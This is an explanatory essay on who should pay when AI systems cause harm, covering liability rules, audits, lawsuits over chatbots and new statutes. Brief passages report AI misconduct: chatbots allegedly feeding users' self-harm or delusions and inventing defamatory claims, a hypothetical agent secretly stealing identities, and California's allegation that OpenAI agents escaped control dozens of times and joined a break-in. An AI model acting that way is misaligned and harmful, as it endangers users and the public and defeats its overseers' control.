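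The victims also have to prove causation. If the fraudster would have written an equally convincing letter without the model, the developer's carelessness made no difference. Similarly, if the developer skipped a safety test, the victims have to show that running it would have changed something, for example by leading the developer to add a filter. Ramakrishnan notes that courts often relax this requirement when a defendant was clearly careless, because otherwise whole groups of deserving victims would lose.

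If several parties are at fault, a court or jury can assign each a percentage of the blame. Suppose victims lose $20 million, and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to a fraudster who has vanished, 25% to the deployer and 15% to the developer. If each party owes only its own share, the victims recover $8 million from the two companies. If the deployer and developer are jointly liable, the victims can collect the full $20 million from either one, and that company can then demand a contribution from the other. If the two companies divide the fraudster's share in proportion to their own, the deployer pays $12.5 million in total and the developer pays $7.5 million.

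Jurors may also want to blame the model. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors could assign fault to the AI system itself. One juror gave it 20% of the fault for revealing confidential information, and explained that the share was low because it was "up to the deployer" to teach it not to. The system has no money, so someone else has to pay its share. The study examines whether that blame shifts to the user or even to a victim who did nothing wrong.

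### What each rule would lead companies to do

Suppose a software company, the deployer, builds a letter-writing assistant on a developer's model and sells it to small businesses. Fraudsters could use it to send convincing fake invoices, and there is a 5% chance each year that they will take $20 million from the public. The developer could add a filter for $200,000 a year, and the deployer could check its customers' identities for $100,000.

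| Precautions | Yearly cost of precautions | Chance of the loss | Expected loss | Total expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | $0 | 5% | $1 million | $1 million |
| Filter only | $200,000 | 2% | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Identity check only | $100,000 | 3% | $600,000 | $700,000 |
| Both | $300,000 | 1% | $200,000 | $500,000 |

Having both is best, because each prevents additional expected losses of twice its cost even when the other is already in place. The filter prevents another $400,000 and the check another $200,000.

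Whether the companies will pay for both depends on the liability rule. The next table assumes that they care only about money, that victims can sue for financial losses and trace them to the assistant, and that the two companies don't bargain with each other.

| Who pays the victims | Filter? | Check? | Total expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither company | No | No | $1 million |
| The developer, always | Yes | No | $600,000 |
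| The deployer, always | No | Yes | $700,000 |
| Both, always, with 60% from the developer | Yes | No | $600,000 |
| Both, always, with 60% from the deployer | No | Yes | $700,000 |
| Whichever company was careless | Yes | Yes | $500,000 |
| The developer, always, but it can recover from a careless deployer | Yes | Yes | $500,000 |

When only one company pays for a harm, the other has no financial reason to reduce it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws on the economist Steven Shavell's work on accidents for the general principle that if several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will tend to do too little.

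Splitting every loss by a fixed percentage fails here because the developer and the deployer would each have to bear more than half. Once the developer has the filter, the check prevents $200,000 of losses, so a deployer that bears half or less won't spend $100,000 on it. Once the deployer runs the check, the filter prevents $400,000 of losses, so a developer that bears half or less won't spend $200,000 on it.

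A negligence rule encourages both companies to take care because a careful company owes nothing. If the deployer runs the check but the developer skips the filter, the developer saves $200,000 but faces $600,000 in expected claims. Even if the court held it liable only for the extra risk, it would face $400,000, which is still more than it saved. The deployer has a similar reason to run the check. However, when both companies are careful, the victims bear the remaining 1% chance of losing $20 million.

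The last rule compensates the victims in that case too. The developer expects to spend $400,000 a year on the filter and on claims, and the deployer spends $100,000 on the check because it would be careless to skip it. This rule is the best one on these numbers, though it makes the developer pay for crimes even when the developer took every worthwhile step to prevent them.

#### Contracts, hidden information and bankruptcy

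A contract can make up for a bad liability rule. Suppose the developer always pays for misuse, and an identity check would save it $200,000 a year but cost the deployer $100,000. The developer could offer the deployer $150,000 a year to run the check, and both would gain. But the developer would have to confirm that the deployer was checking identities, and it might need to make the same arrangement with thousands of other deployers.

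Hidden information weakens negligence liability in particular. Suppose the deployer runs the check, the developer skips the filter, and victims can prove this carelessness in only 30% of cases. The developer's expected claims fall from $600,000 to $180,000, which is less than the filter costs, so it won't buy one. The developer could also escape liability if a court underestimated how well the filter would have worked.

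Bankruptcy weakens some liability rules more than others. Suppose the developer is a start-up with only $8 million, and the deployer already runs the check. If the developer always pays for harm, the filter cuts its chance of losing that $8 million from 3% to 1%. That reduction is worth $160,000, so the developer won't spend $200,000 on the filter. Under negligence, the filter removes the developer's liability altogether, which is worth $240,000, so the developer will buy it. Ramakrishnan uses the same reasoning to argue that negligence gives better incentives when a disaster could cost more than a developer owns. This advantage disappears if the developer is poor enough, since one with $4 million would skip the filter under either rule.

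### Proposals for dividing the cost

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes making each company liable for the layers of a system it controls. Being named the owner of a system would not by itself make a deployer responsible for layers it can't control. In the fraud example, the developer would answer for the filter and the deployer for the identity check. This division fits most of the facts well, but it works less well when a safeguard needs both companies, such as spotting one fraudster who uses several deployers' products.

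In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) argues that developers should face strict liability because courts in negligence cases ask questions that are too narrow. After a road accident, they ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a heavy car. Weil expects them to ask whether a developer used established safety practices, but not whether it should have built the model. Strict liability would make the developer consider both questions. It would also protect people who aren't the developer's customers and so can't put pressure on it by taking their business elsewhere.

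Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find it careless to release a model at all if the remaining danger is too great. Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because developers would pay for all the harm a model does but couldn't charge for all the good. If a developer had to pay whenever someone used information about safe doses of a medicine to harm themselves, it would train the model to refuse many harmless questions. In response, Weil proposes subsidising the socially useful kinds of AI development. Ramakrishnan doubts this would help, because a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to refuse each risky question.

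For misuse, Ramakrishnan has the better argument, since the ability that helps a fraudster write a letter also helps an honest shopkeeper. Weil's argument is more persuasive for malfunctions, and the bill Weil helped design, Rhode Island's SB 358, reflects this. It would make a developer liable if its model did something that would be a tort for a human, provided that neither the user nor a company that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. For example, the bill would apply if a user told an agent to start an internet business and the agent secretly stole people's identities instead. It wouldn't make the developer liable in the letter-writing example, because the user intends the fraud.

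Ramakrishnan would rely mainly on negligence and make it easier to prove. If a model behaved much like a serious human wrongdoer, or clearly failed to meet legitimate expectations of safety, victims could take their case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This would help victims of misuse less, because a model that writes an ordinary invoice for a fraudster has done nothing obviously wrong.

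A fourth approach puts the burden of proof on the companies. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) bases this on American toxic waste cleanup law, under which each contributor is liable for its share and must produce evidence to dispute that share. This makes sense for language models because the companies, not the victims, hold the logs. But if the companies were also jointly liable, a rich developer could have to pay for a bankrupt deployer's carelessness.

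Compulsory insurance can cover damages that a bankrupt company could not pay. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) uses the example of nuclear power, whose American operators must carry insurance. If the start-up with $8 million had to insure the whole $20 million loss, the filter would lower an accurately priced premium by about $400,000 a year, so the start-up would buy the filter. The paper also argues for placing more of the liability on developers as models become more autonomous, because the companies operating them can do less to prevent harm. That argument is weaker for fraud, because a deployer can still check who its customers are.

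Insurers would need to know how much a filter reduces the risk, and so far they have little experience from which to estimate this. Ramakrishnan also doubts that developers could insure against every misuse of a general-purpose model. The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* summarises Mark Geistfeld's related argument that expanding strict liability would substantially raise the cost of compensating people through insurance. Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan are leading the institute's project on principles for AI liability, so their views may influence American courts. The project covers only injuries and property damage, which leaves out most fraud.

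For ordinary fraud, the best approach is probably to hold each company liable only if it was negligent, hold them jointly liable if both were, and require insurance for any company too small to pay damages. Some victims would go uncompensated because the companies had been careful, but a public fund could cover them more cheaply than lawsuits could.

### Fine-tuned models

Now suppose the software company fine-tunes the model on old business letters and accidentally disables the filter. The chance of the loss rises from 1% to 3%, which adds $400,000 a year to the expected loss. Under a rule based on control, the software company should be responsible for the increase, because it changed the model and could have tested it again. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* similarly argues that when a company strips the safeguards from a model it accesses through an API, the developer's liability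 should fall and the deployer's or user's should rise.

General strict liability would still hold the developer responsible for harm from a change to its model that it may never have seen. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that takes a copy of a model and carelessly fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient gets a wrong diagnosis, the university may be liable, but Ramakrishnan thinks the developer shouldn't be unless it had reason to expect carelessness.

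This is right if the developer hands over a copy of the model and explains the risks, but less convincing if the developer runs the fine-tuning service itself. The developer can then retest each customer's version automatically, and it knows better than most customers that harmless training data can weaken a filter. If it sold the service without a warning or a test, it should share the blame. A court can consider all of this, whereas the EU's threshold for modified models depends on computing power.

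### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up most of its later chances to prevent misuse. Users can remove its filters, and a fraudster who runs the model at home doesn't have to pass an identity check. The developer is the only company left to sue, and the main question is whether it should have released the weights.

Under negligence law, a court could compare the added danger of releasing a model with the benefits. If criminals could already download an equally capable model, one more release might add little risk, and it might help security researchers more than attackers. If the model was the first that could guide a novice through a major cyberattack, the developer would need a much better reason for releasing it, and could have given it to defenders first.

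The Legal Priorities Project recommended strict liability for malicious use of open weights and of stolen models, according to *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability*. This would give victims a better chance of compensation, but it could also end many useful releases, and criminals might instead download models from developers that American courts can't reach.

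Either way, victims have to show which model the criminal used. An API keeps records that may prove it, but a downloaded copy may leave none. Ramakrishnan points out that this rewards the developer for choosing the riskier kind of release. A negligence rule partly offsets this reward, because a court might find the release itself careless. But a victim who can't identify the model will lose under both rules. A compensation fund could help by paying without full proof of the cause. The American fund for vaccine injuries already makes about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury, according to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*.

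Product liability could also fall on the wrong person. It covers everyone in a product's chain of distribution, and Ramakrishnan worries that extending it to non-commercial releases would make a hobbyist liable for a free app built on a defective open model. The hobbyist may have had no way to discover the defect.

### Usage policies, indemnities and insurance exclusions

Contracts were once the main way to assign liability, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* recounts, and they still strongly influence who ends up paying.

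A developer's usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model, such as commit fraud. The policy gives the developer grounds to close an account and to claim damages from a deployer that ignored obvious abuse. But a fraudster will ignore the policy, and the victims never agreed to it. If the developer bans fraud but doesn't look for it, the policy is poor evidence that the developer took care.

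An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Suppose the law makes the developer pay every victim of the fake invoices, but the developer's terms require the deployer to indemnify it. The victims get the same money, but the developer no longer has a financial reason to buy the filter. The deployer will run its check, and the total expected cost will be $700,000 instead of $600,000. A large bank might refuse those terms or insist on the filter, but a small company that accepts standard terms online usually can't.

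Limits on liability can likewise leave the developer with too little reason to add the filter. Suppose the deployer has to pay the victims, and its contract lets it recover no more than a year's fees, say $300,000, from a careless developer. With the check in place, a developer without the filter faces a 3% chance each year of owing $300,000. The filter would save it only $9,000 a year on average, so it won't spend $200,000 on one.

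If a deployer's insurance policy excludes crimes committed with AI, the deployer has to cover losses from fraud itself. This gives a wealthy deployer more reason to check identities, but a poor one may go bankrupt and leave the victims unpaid. If the policy instead covers fraud in full at a flat price, the deployer saves nothing by checking identities. The insurer should cover the loss and charge less to deployers that check identities, and someone has to verify that they do.

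### Whether a passed audit should reduce liability

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield proposed a larger role for private overseers in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. It would require AI companies to buy the services of one of these regulators, which could impose requirements and collect fines. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but not on how far they met the government's goals.

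This could bring in expertise that governments lack. But the competition could also lower standards, since a company that can choose its regulator may prefer a lenient one, as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which builds on the idea, suggests making regulators' staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the boards, and limiting the proportion of staff who come from it. These rules would reduce personal conflicts of interest, but a regulator would still want to keep its customers.

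Regulatory markets require companies to take part, but California's SB 813 began as a voluntary scheme, so it needed to give them an incentive to join. The office of Senator McNerney, who introduced the bill, said certified developers would be eligible for legal protections. Under the draft of March 2025, a certificate from a private body would have been a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

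The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) gave an example of how far the immunity would have reached. If a company noticed serious faults in certified software for self-driving cars and put the cars on the road anyway, the family of a pedestrian killed by one of them couldn't have sued the company or the developer. The committee thought the immunity would remove the reason to keep looking for new dangers after certification. Deployers would even have had a reason not to look, so that nobody could accuse them of causing harm intentionally.

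The fraud example would show the same problem if the defence covered financial losses. Suppose the certifier requires the filter. The developer installs it, but the deployer is now immune too and drops the identity check, so the total expected cost is $600,000. If the certifier fails to notice that the filter doesn't work, the chance of the loss returns to 5%, and the victims can sue only the fraudster.

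Supporters of the bill, including a group of academics and civil society experts, argued that independent specialists could update safety standards faster than a government agency. That is a good reason to use specialists, but it doesn't show why their approval should cancel a victim's claim. The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that courts can already consider whether a company met a sound standard. The supporters' better argument is that few developers will volunteer for a demanding audit without a reward. The committee suggested that the trust of customers and public purchasers might be enough of a reward. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and expected only a handful of organisations to qualify.

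In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took due care unless the victim produced evidence to the contrary. The presumption wouldn't have protected deployers, so in the fraud example the software company would have kept its identity check. Victims already have to prove carelessness in a negligence case, so the presumption might have changed little in a strong case, though it could have mattered more in a weak one where the victim couldn't get the developer's internal records.

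The presumption later disappeared. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) doesn't list it among the provisions of the January 2026 draft, though its section on costs still mentions a presumption. Under the law enacted in September 2026, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

The value of an audit depends on what the auditor examined. A thorough test of a model's filter in March is weak evidence about a fraud in November if the developer has changed the model since then, and it is no evidence that the deployer was careful. English courts might give a passed audit more weight because of the rule from the *Bolam* case. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes this rule, under which professionals aren't negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their profession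 accepts.

An audit can also hurt the developer that commissions it. If the auditor warns that a filter is failing and the developer does nothing, the report will be strong evidence for the victims and might lead to punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and concludes that liability can't replace regulation before release.

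A narrow safe harbour could reduce this problem while still letting victims claim their actual losses. For example, the law could rule out punitive damages based on a fault that an auditor discovered, as long as the developer didn't already know about it and fixed it by a set deadline. This concession is less necessary where the law requires audits, as Illinois will from 2028, because a developer can't avoid the evidence by declining to hire an auditor.

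## What courts and liability laws have decided

Two of the best-known lawsuits over chatbots ended with a ruling on whether the company was at fault. Air Canada lost one, over a few hundred dollars, and OpenAI won the other. Most other rulings so far came on a motion to dismiss, when the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. A plaintiff who survives that stage can gather evidence, but neither that ruling nor a settlement establishes that the company is liable.

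### Companies that deploy or sell AI tools

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares after a grandmother's death. It answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt sued for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

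In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal that handles small claims held the airline liable as the deployer of a chatbot, but the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so the case offers no guidance on whether a supplier should share the blame.

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a company that supplies hiring software can be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software. He sued Workday instead of the employers, mainly for disparate impact, which occurs when a practice shuts out a protected group more than others, even unintentionally. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that employers had delegated the rejection of applicants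 to Workday, which could make Workday their agent and directly liable under discrimination law. In May 2025, the judge provisionally let the age claims go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

Both rulings are early, and neither found that the software discriminates. The judge distinguished Workday's alleged role from that of a spreadsheet seller, which takes no part in hiring decisions. By that reasoning, a developer that rents out a general-purpose model looks more like the spreadsheet seller, and one that sells a ready-made hiring agent looks more like Workday.

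### Developers of chatbots

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with invented characters on the app Character.AI. According to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025), Garcia alleged that the company had programmed its chatbots to present themselves as a real person, a psychotherapist and a lover. Garcia also sued Google as a co-creator of the technology.

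In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, she held that the companies plausibly owed a duty of care because the risks of such humanlike systems were foreseeable. She accepted that the app could be a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The companies also argued that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. Futurism reported that Conway was not persuaded at that stage because they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

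Conway also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component. A trial might have shown how a jury would divide fault between a model's supplier and the company behind the app. But Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so *Garcia v. Character Technologies* leaves only an early ruling that does not bind other courts.

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed that August, his parents sued over ChatGPT for defective design and negligence. They allege that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm but that nothing stopped the conversations. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times, and blamed "misuse", including breaches of terms that bar minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent.

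OpenAI argues that the user's own conduct caused the death, though the user is also the victim. This defence may reduce the damages even if it doesn't defeat the claim, because California juries can assign part of the fault to the person harmed. But it is harder to make about a 16-year-old than about an adult fraudster. OpenAI will also struggle to call the death unforeseeable if the parents can prove that its software detected the danger hundreds of times.

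No trial has tested these arguments yet. In early 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered courts to handle *Raine* together with about a dozen other cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) describes those cases as alleging that ChatGPT harmed users' mental health. The judge paused the proceedings until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The cases share the question of whether GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, is a defective product, according to Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, filed four more suits in October and expects them to be added to the coordinated cases.

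#### False statements about people

In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI before trial in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and ChatGPT falsely described Walters as accused of embezzlement. The judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken this as fact, because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and soon established that the claim was false. The judge also found that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was careless or that the statement caused any harm.

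This was a ruling on the merits, but the facts were unusually favourable to OpenAI. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has a more promising case against Google because he alleges many more falsehoods, including that Google's Bard chatbot accused him of sexual assault. Claims Journal (2026) reported that a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the suit in July 2026 and said that its early stages depend on ordinary defamation law. The judge also declined to rule out Starbuck's theory that Google deliberately built bias into the model, although Starbuck got it from the chatbot itself. Google can still win once both sides have produced their evidence, as OpenAI did.

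### Victims of a user's crime

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, but the shooter opened another. Victims, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco.

British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Altman later wrote to the town of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police, but his apology is not an admission that the law required the company to do so.

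In September, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reported OpenAI's first response, that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. On December 7, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss them, arguing that it had no duty to warn anyone. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) says the company also told the court that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These numbers support OpenAI's case that it designed the product responsibly, but they are less helpful on the warning claim, because OpenAI could also have seen from so many refusals that something was wrong.

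Several other victims' suits had also produced only procedural or emergency rulings:

- A widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI says it could not have known the plan, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow is also contesting its free-speech defence, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.
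- Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to throw out his estate's suit merely because a related case was under way in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.
- A woman who feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her won a temporary order in April 2026 that kept his account locked. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* adds that OpenAI had to give her lawyers his chat logs.
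- Women whom Grok, xAI's model, depicted in sexual deepfakes are suing xAI. In September 2026, a federal judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

The stalking order is the most practical of these. It came within days of the lawsuit, when it could still prevent harm, and no one had to prove that OpenAI was at fault. But the woman already knew who was threatening her and which product he used, and most victims of misuse would not know this.

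### Whether a developer must warn the police

American law generally doesn't require people to report what they know about someone else's plans. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 decision in which the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty rests on the special relationship between therapist and patient. OpenAI argues that it has no such relationship with its users, and that even a therapist's duty is limited to serious threats against a readily identifiable person.

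This is a good argument under the existing precedents. A therapist treats a limited number of patients and is trained to judge whether a threat is serious, whereas OpenAI has more than a billion users. Police could do little if they were sent every automated flag, because almost all would probably be false alarms.

The Tumbler Ridge claim is much narrower, because it concerns an account that trained staff had allegedly reviewed and considered dangerous enough to report. If those allegations are true, OpenAI had already done the difficult work of identifying the account, and calling the police would have taken very little effort. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that a call in June 2025 would have prevented an attack eight months later, which depends on how the police would have responded.

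If a court imposed a duty only on companies that review dangerous conversations, other companies would have a reason not to review them. Legislators could avoid this by requiring every large chatbot provider to do a reasonable amount of monitoring, and to report to the police only when a trained reviewer finds a credible threat to life. They would also have to protect companies from lawsuits over honest mistakes, because a false report can send armed officers to an innocent person's home.

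The plaintiffs may not need to establish a duty to warn, because they can also argue that ChatGPT itself contributed to the attack. A company has to take reasonable care over its own conduct even without a special relationship. The chat logs will be important evidence for this claim. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of them released, with limited redactions for material such as advice on weapons. Corley called ChatGPT's responses to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems a "central issue", according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She also found that OpenAI had not shown that a federal electronic communications privacy law applies to ChatGPT. If other judges agree, victims will find it easier to see a model's responses, as long as the conversation was saved.

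### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a fraudster posts a fake investment offer on a social network, victims generally can't sue the network over the offer. But a language model generates new text, so the company that runs it may count as having helped create that text.

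The clearest test so far involved Meta's advertising software, which scammers used to promote Chinese penny stocks. Victims sued Meta in two groups of cases, and the same judge ruled on both on March 24, 2026. The judge refused to apply Section 230 in *Bouck v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI had generated some of the false text and images. The judge dismissed the claims in *Suddeth v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements.

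*Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests one reading of *Bouck*, in which Section 230 protects text copied word for word from a user or another source but not newly generated material. Under that reading, a letter-writing assistant that turns a fraudster's request into a convincing fake invoice would have no protection, even though the fraud was the user's idea.

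*Bouck* addressed two other obstacles to holding a company responsible for a user's crime. Meta argued that it didn't know the advertisements were fraudulent because software had reviewed them. The judge called this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to have software do the first check. A post on Goldman's blog criticizes the ruling for never properly considering when a company "knows" what its software has processed. That criticism is fair, since scanning millions of messages with software doesn't give a company the knowledge a human reader would have. On negligence, the judge found that the victims didn't have to show a special relationship, because Meta had allegedly done more than "sit idle" while fraudsters used its platforms. The victims of Tumbler Ridge could use the same reasoning.

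The judge nonetheless dismissed the victims' case in *Bouck* in June because a federal statute bars many state-law claims over false statements that lead people to buy securities. Another judge followed that reasoning in two similar cases in July. The March ruling therefore gives future plaintiffs modest support, and the lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter stress that it was based on allegations assumed to be true, without any findings of fact.

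In *Ryan v. X Corp.*, a federal court in California held that a platform keeps its Section 230 protection when it uses generative AI to moderate users' posts, according to Crowell & Moring. That is consistent with *Bouck*, because deciding whether to remove a post is different from writing one. AI companies could argue that a chatbot merely recombines other people's words. According to an opinion piece in the Daily Journal, that argument should fail when the false information never existed before the chatbot produced it. Character.AI had not raised Section 230 against Garcia by October 2025, Fortune reported, which suggests the company had little confidence in the defence.

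Section 230 probably won't protect developers from liability for most text that their models write, though appeal courts could disagree. Developers have other defences, including free speech, lack of a duty and the user's own choice to commit a crime, and these will probably decide more cases than Section 230 will.

### What states must prove against OpenAI

States can sue before they identify every victim, and they can seek changes in a company's behaviour as well as money. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. He also alleges that OpenAI told his office its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that California had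 singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June. On September 28, the state asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

| Claim | What the state has to prove | What it wants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California: unfair competition | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice; for deception, that the safety claims were likely to mislead the public | Changes to OpenAI's practices, repayment of losses and up to $2,500 per violation |
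| California: public nuisance | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, and knowledge of the hazard | A court order to end the danger |
| Florida: temporary injunction | A substantial likelihood of winning the case, irreparable harm without the order, no adequate alternative such as damages, and a benefit to the public | Restrictions on new models and on minors' use until the case ends |

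California's deception claim looks easier to prove than its nuisance claim. Bonta can compare OpenAI's public promises with its internal records, and he doesn't have to show that any particular customer relied on the promises. Nuisance law has mostly dealt with hazards that affect many people directly, such as lead paint and polluted water, whereas the Hugging Face attack mainly affected one company. Bonta will probably have to persuade the court that the risk of a worse attack itself interferes with public rights.

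The size of any penalty depends on how the court counts violations. The maximum would be $1.75 million if it counted each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack as a violation, and $2.5 billion if it counted a misleading statement once for each of a million Californian users. The evidence may matter more than the penalty, because California's case depends on whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, which METR's inquiry could not consider.

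Florida is asking for much more, and a judge would have to rule on less evidence because the decision would come before a full trial. Florida courts sometimes relax the requirement of irreparable harm when a statute lets the state seek an injunction, which would help the state. But the judge would also have to decide what an independent safeguard is and who could approve one, and no American body yet accredits anyone to do that. A narrower order, such as one barring particular tests until an outsider has checked the containment, would be easier to justify and enforce.

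Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly argue that it made unfounded safety claims and collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. The nine state courts, including Florida's, could reach different answers on nearly identical facts.

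### New liability statutes

#### Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, whether a customer downloads it or uses it online. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defective products. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they can consider its ability to keep learning after release.

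The directive makes it easier for victims to get compensation. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume the product defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. Companies can't exclude this liability by contract. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the harm, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. This weakens the defence that a criminal's free choice caused the harm, which American courts still have to consider.

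However, a victim of misuse must first prove that the model was defective, and a model isn't defective just because it helped a criminal. The directive's preamble counts misuse as foreseeable if it is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and planning a murder would hardly meet that test. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. It excludes purely financial losses, so it doesn't help victims of the fake invoices. The preamble also says that information is not a product, so courts will have to decide whether dangerous advice from a chatbot is information or the result of defective software.

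Under the directive, if a defective model makes a deployer's product defective, the victim can claim the full amount from either the model's developer or the deployer, who then divide the cost under national law. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects hobbyists.

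A deployer that only uses someone else's product, such as a hospital that bought a diagnostic tool, usually isn't a manufacturer, so victims would have to sue it under national negligence law. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped them by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's carelessness had caused the AI's output. In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Europe therefore has stronger rules for those who make AI products than for those who use them, and stronger rules for injuries than for financial losses or discrimination.

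#### California and Congress

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. California's courts must now reject this defence, as the Canadian tribunal rejected a similar one from Air Canada. The law creates no new grounds for a claim and still allows other defences, including lack of causation, lack of foreseeability and the fault of other people. In *Raine*, OpenAI can still argue that the way Raine used ChatGPT caused the harm, but not that ChatGPT caused it autonomously.

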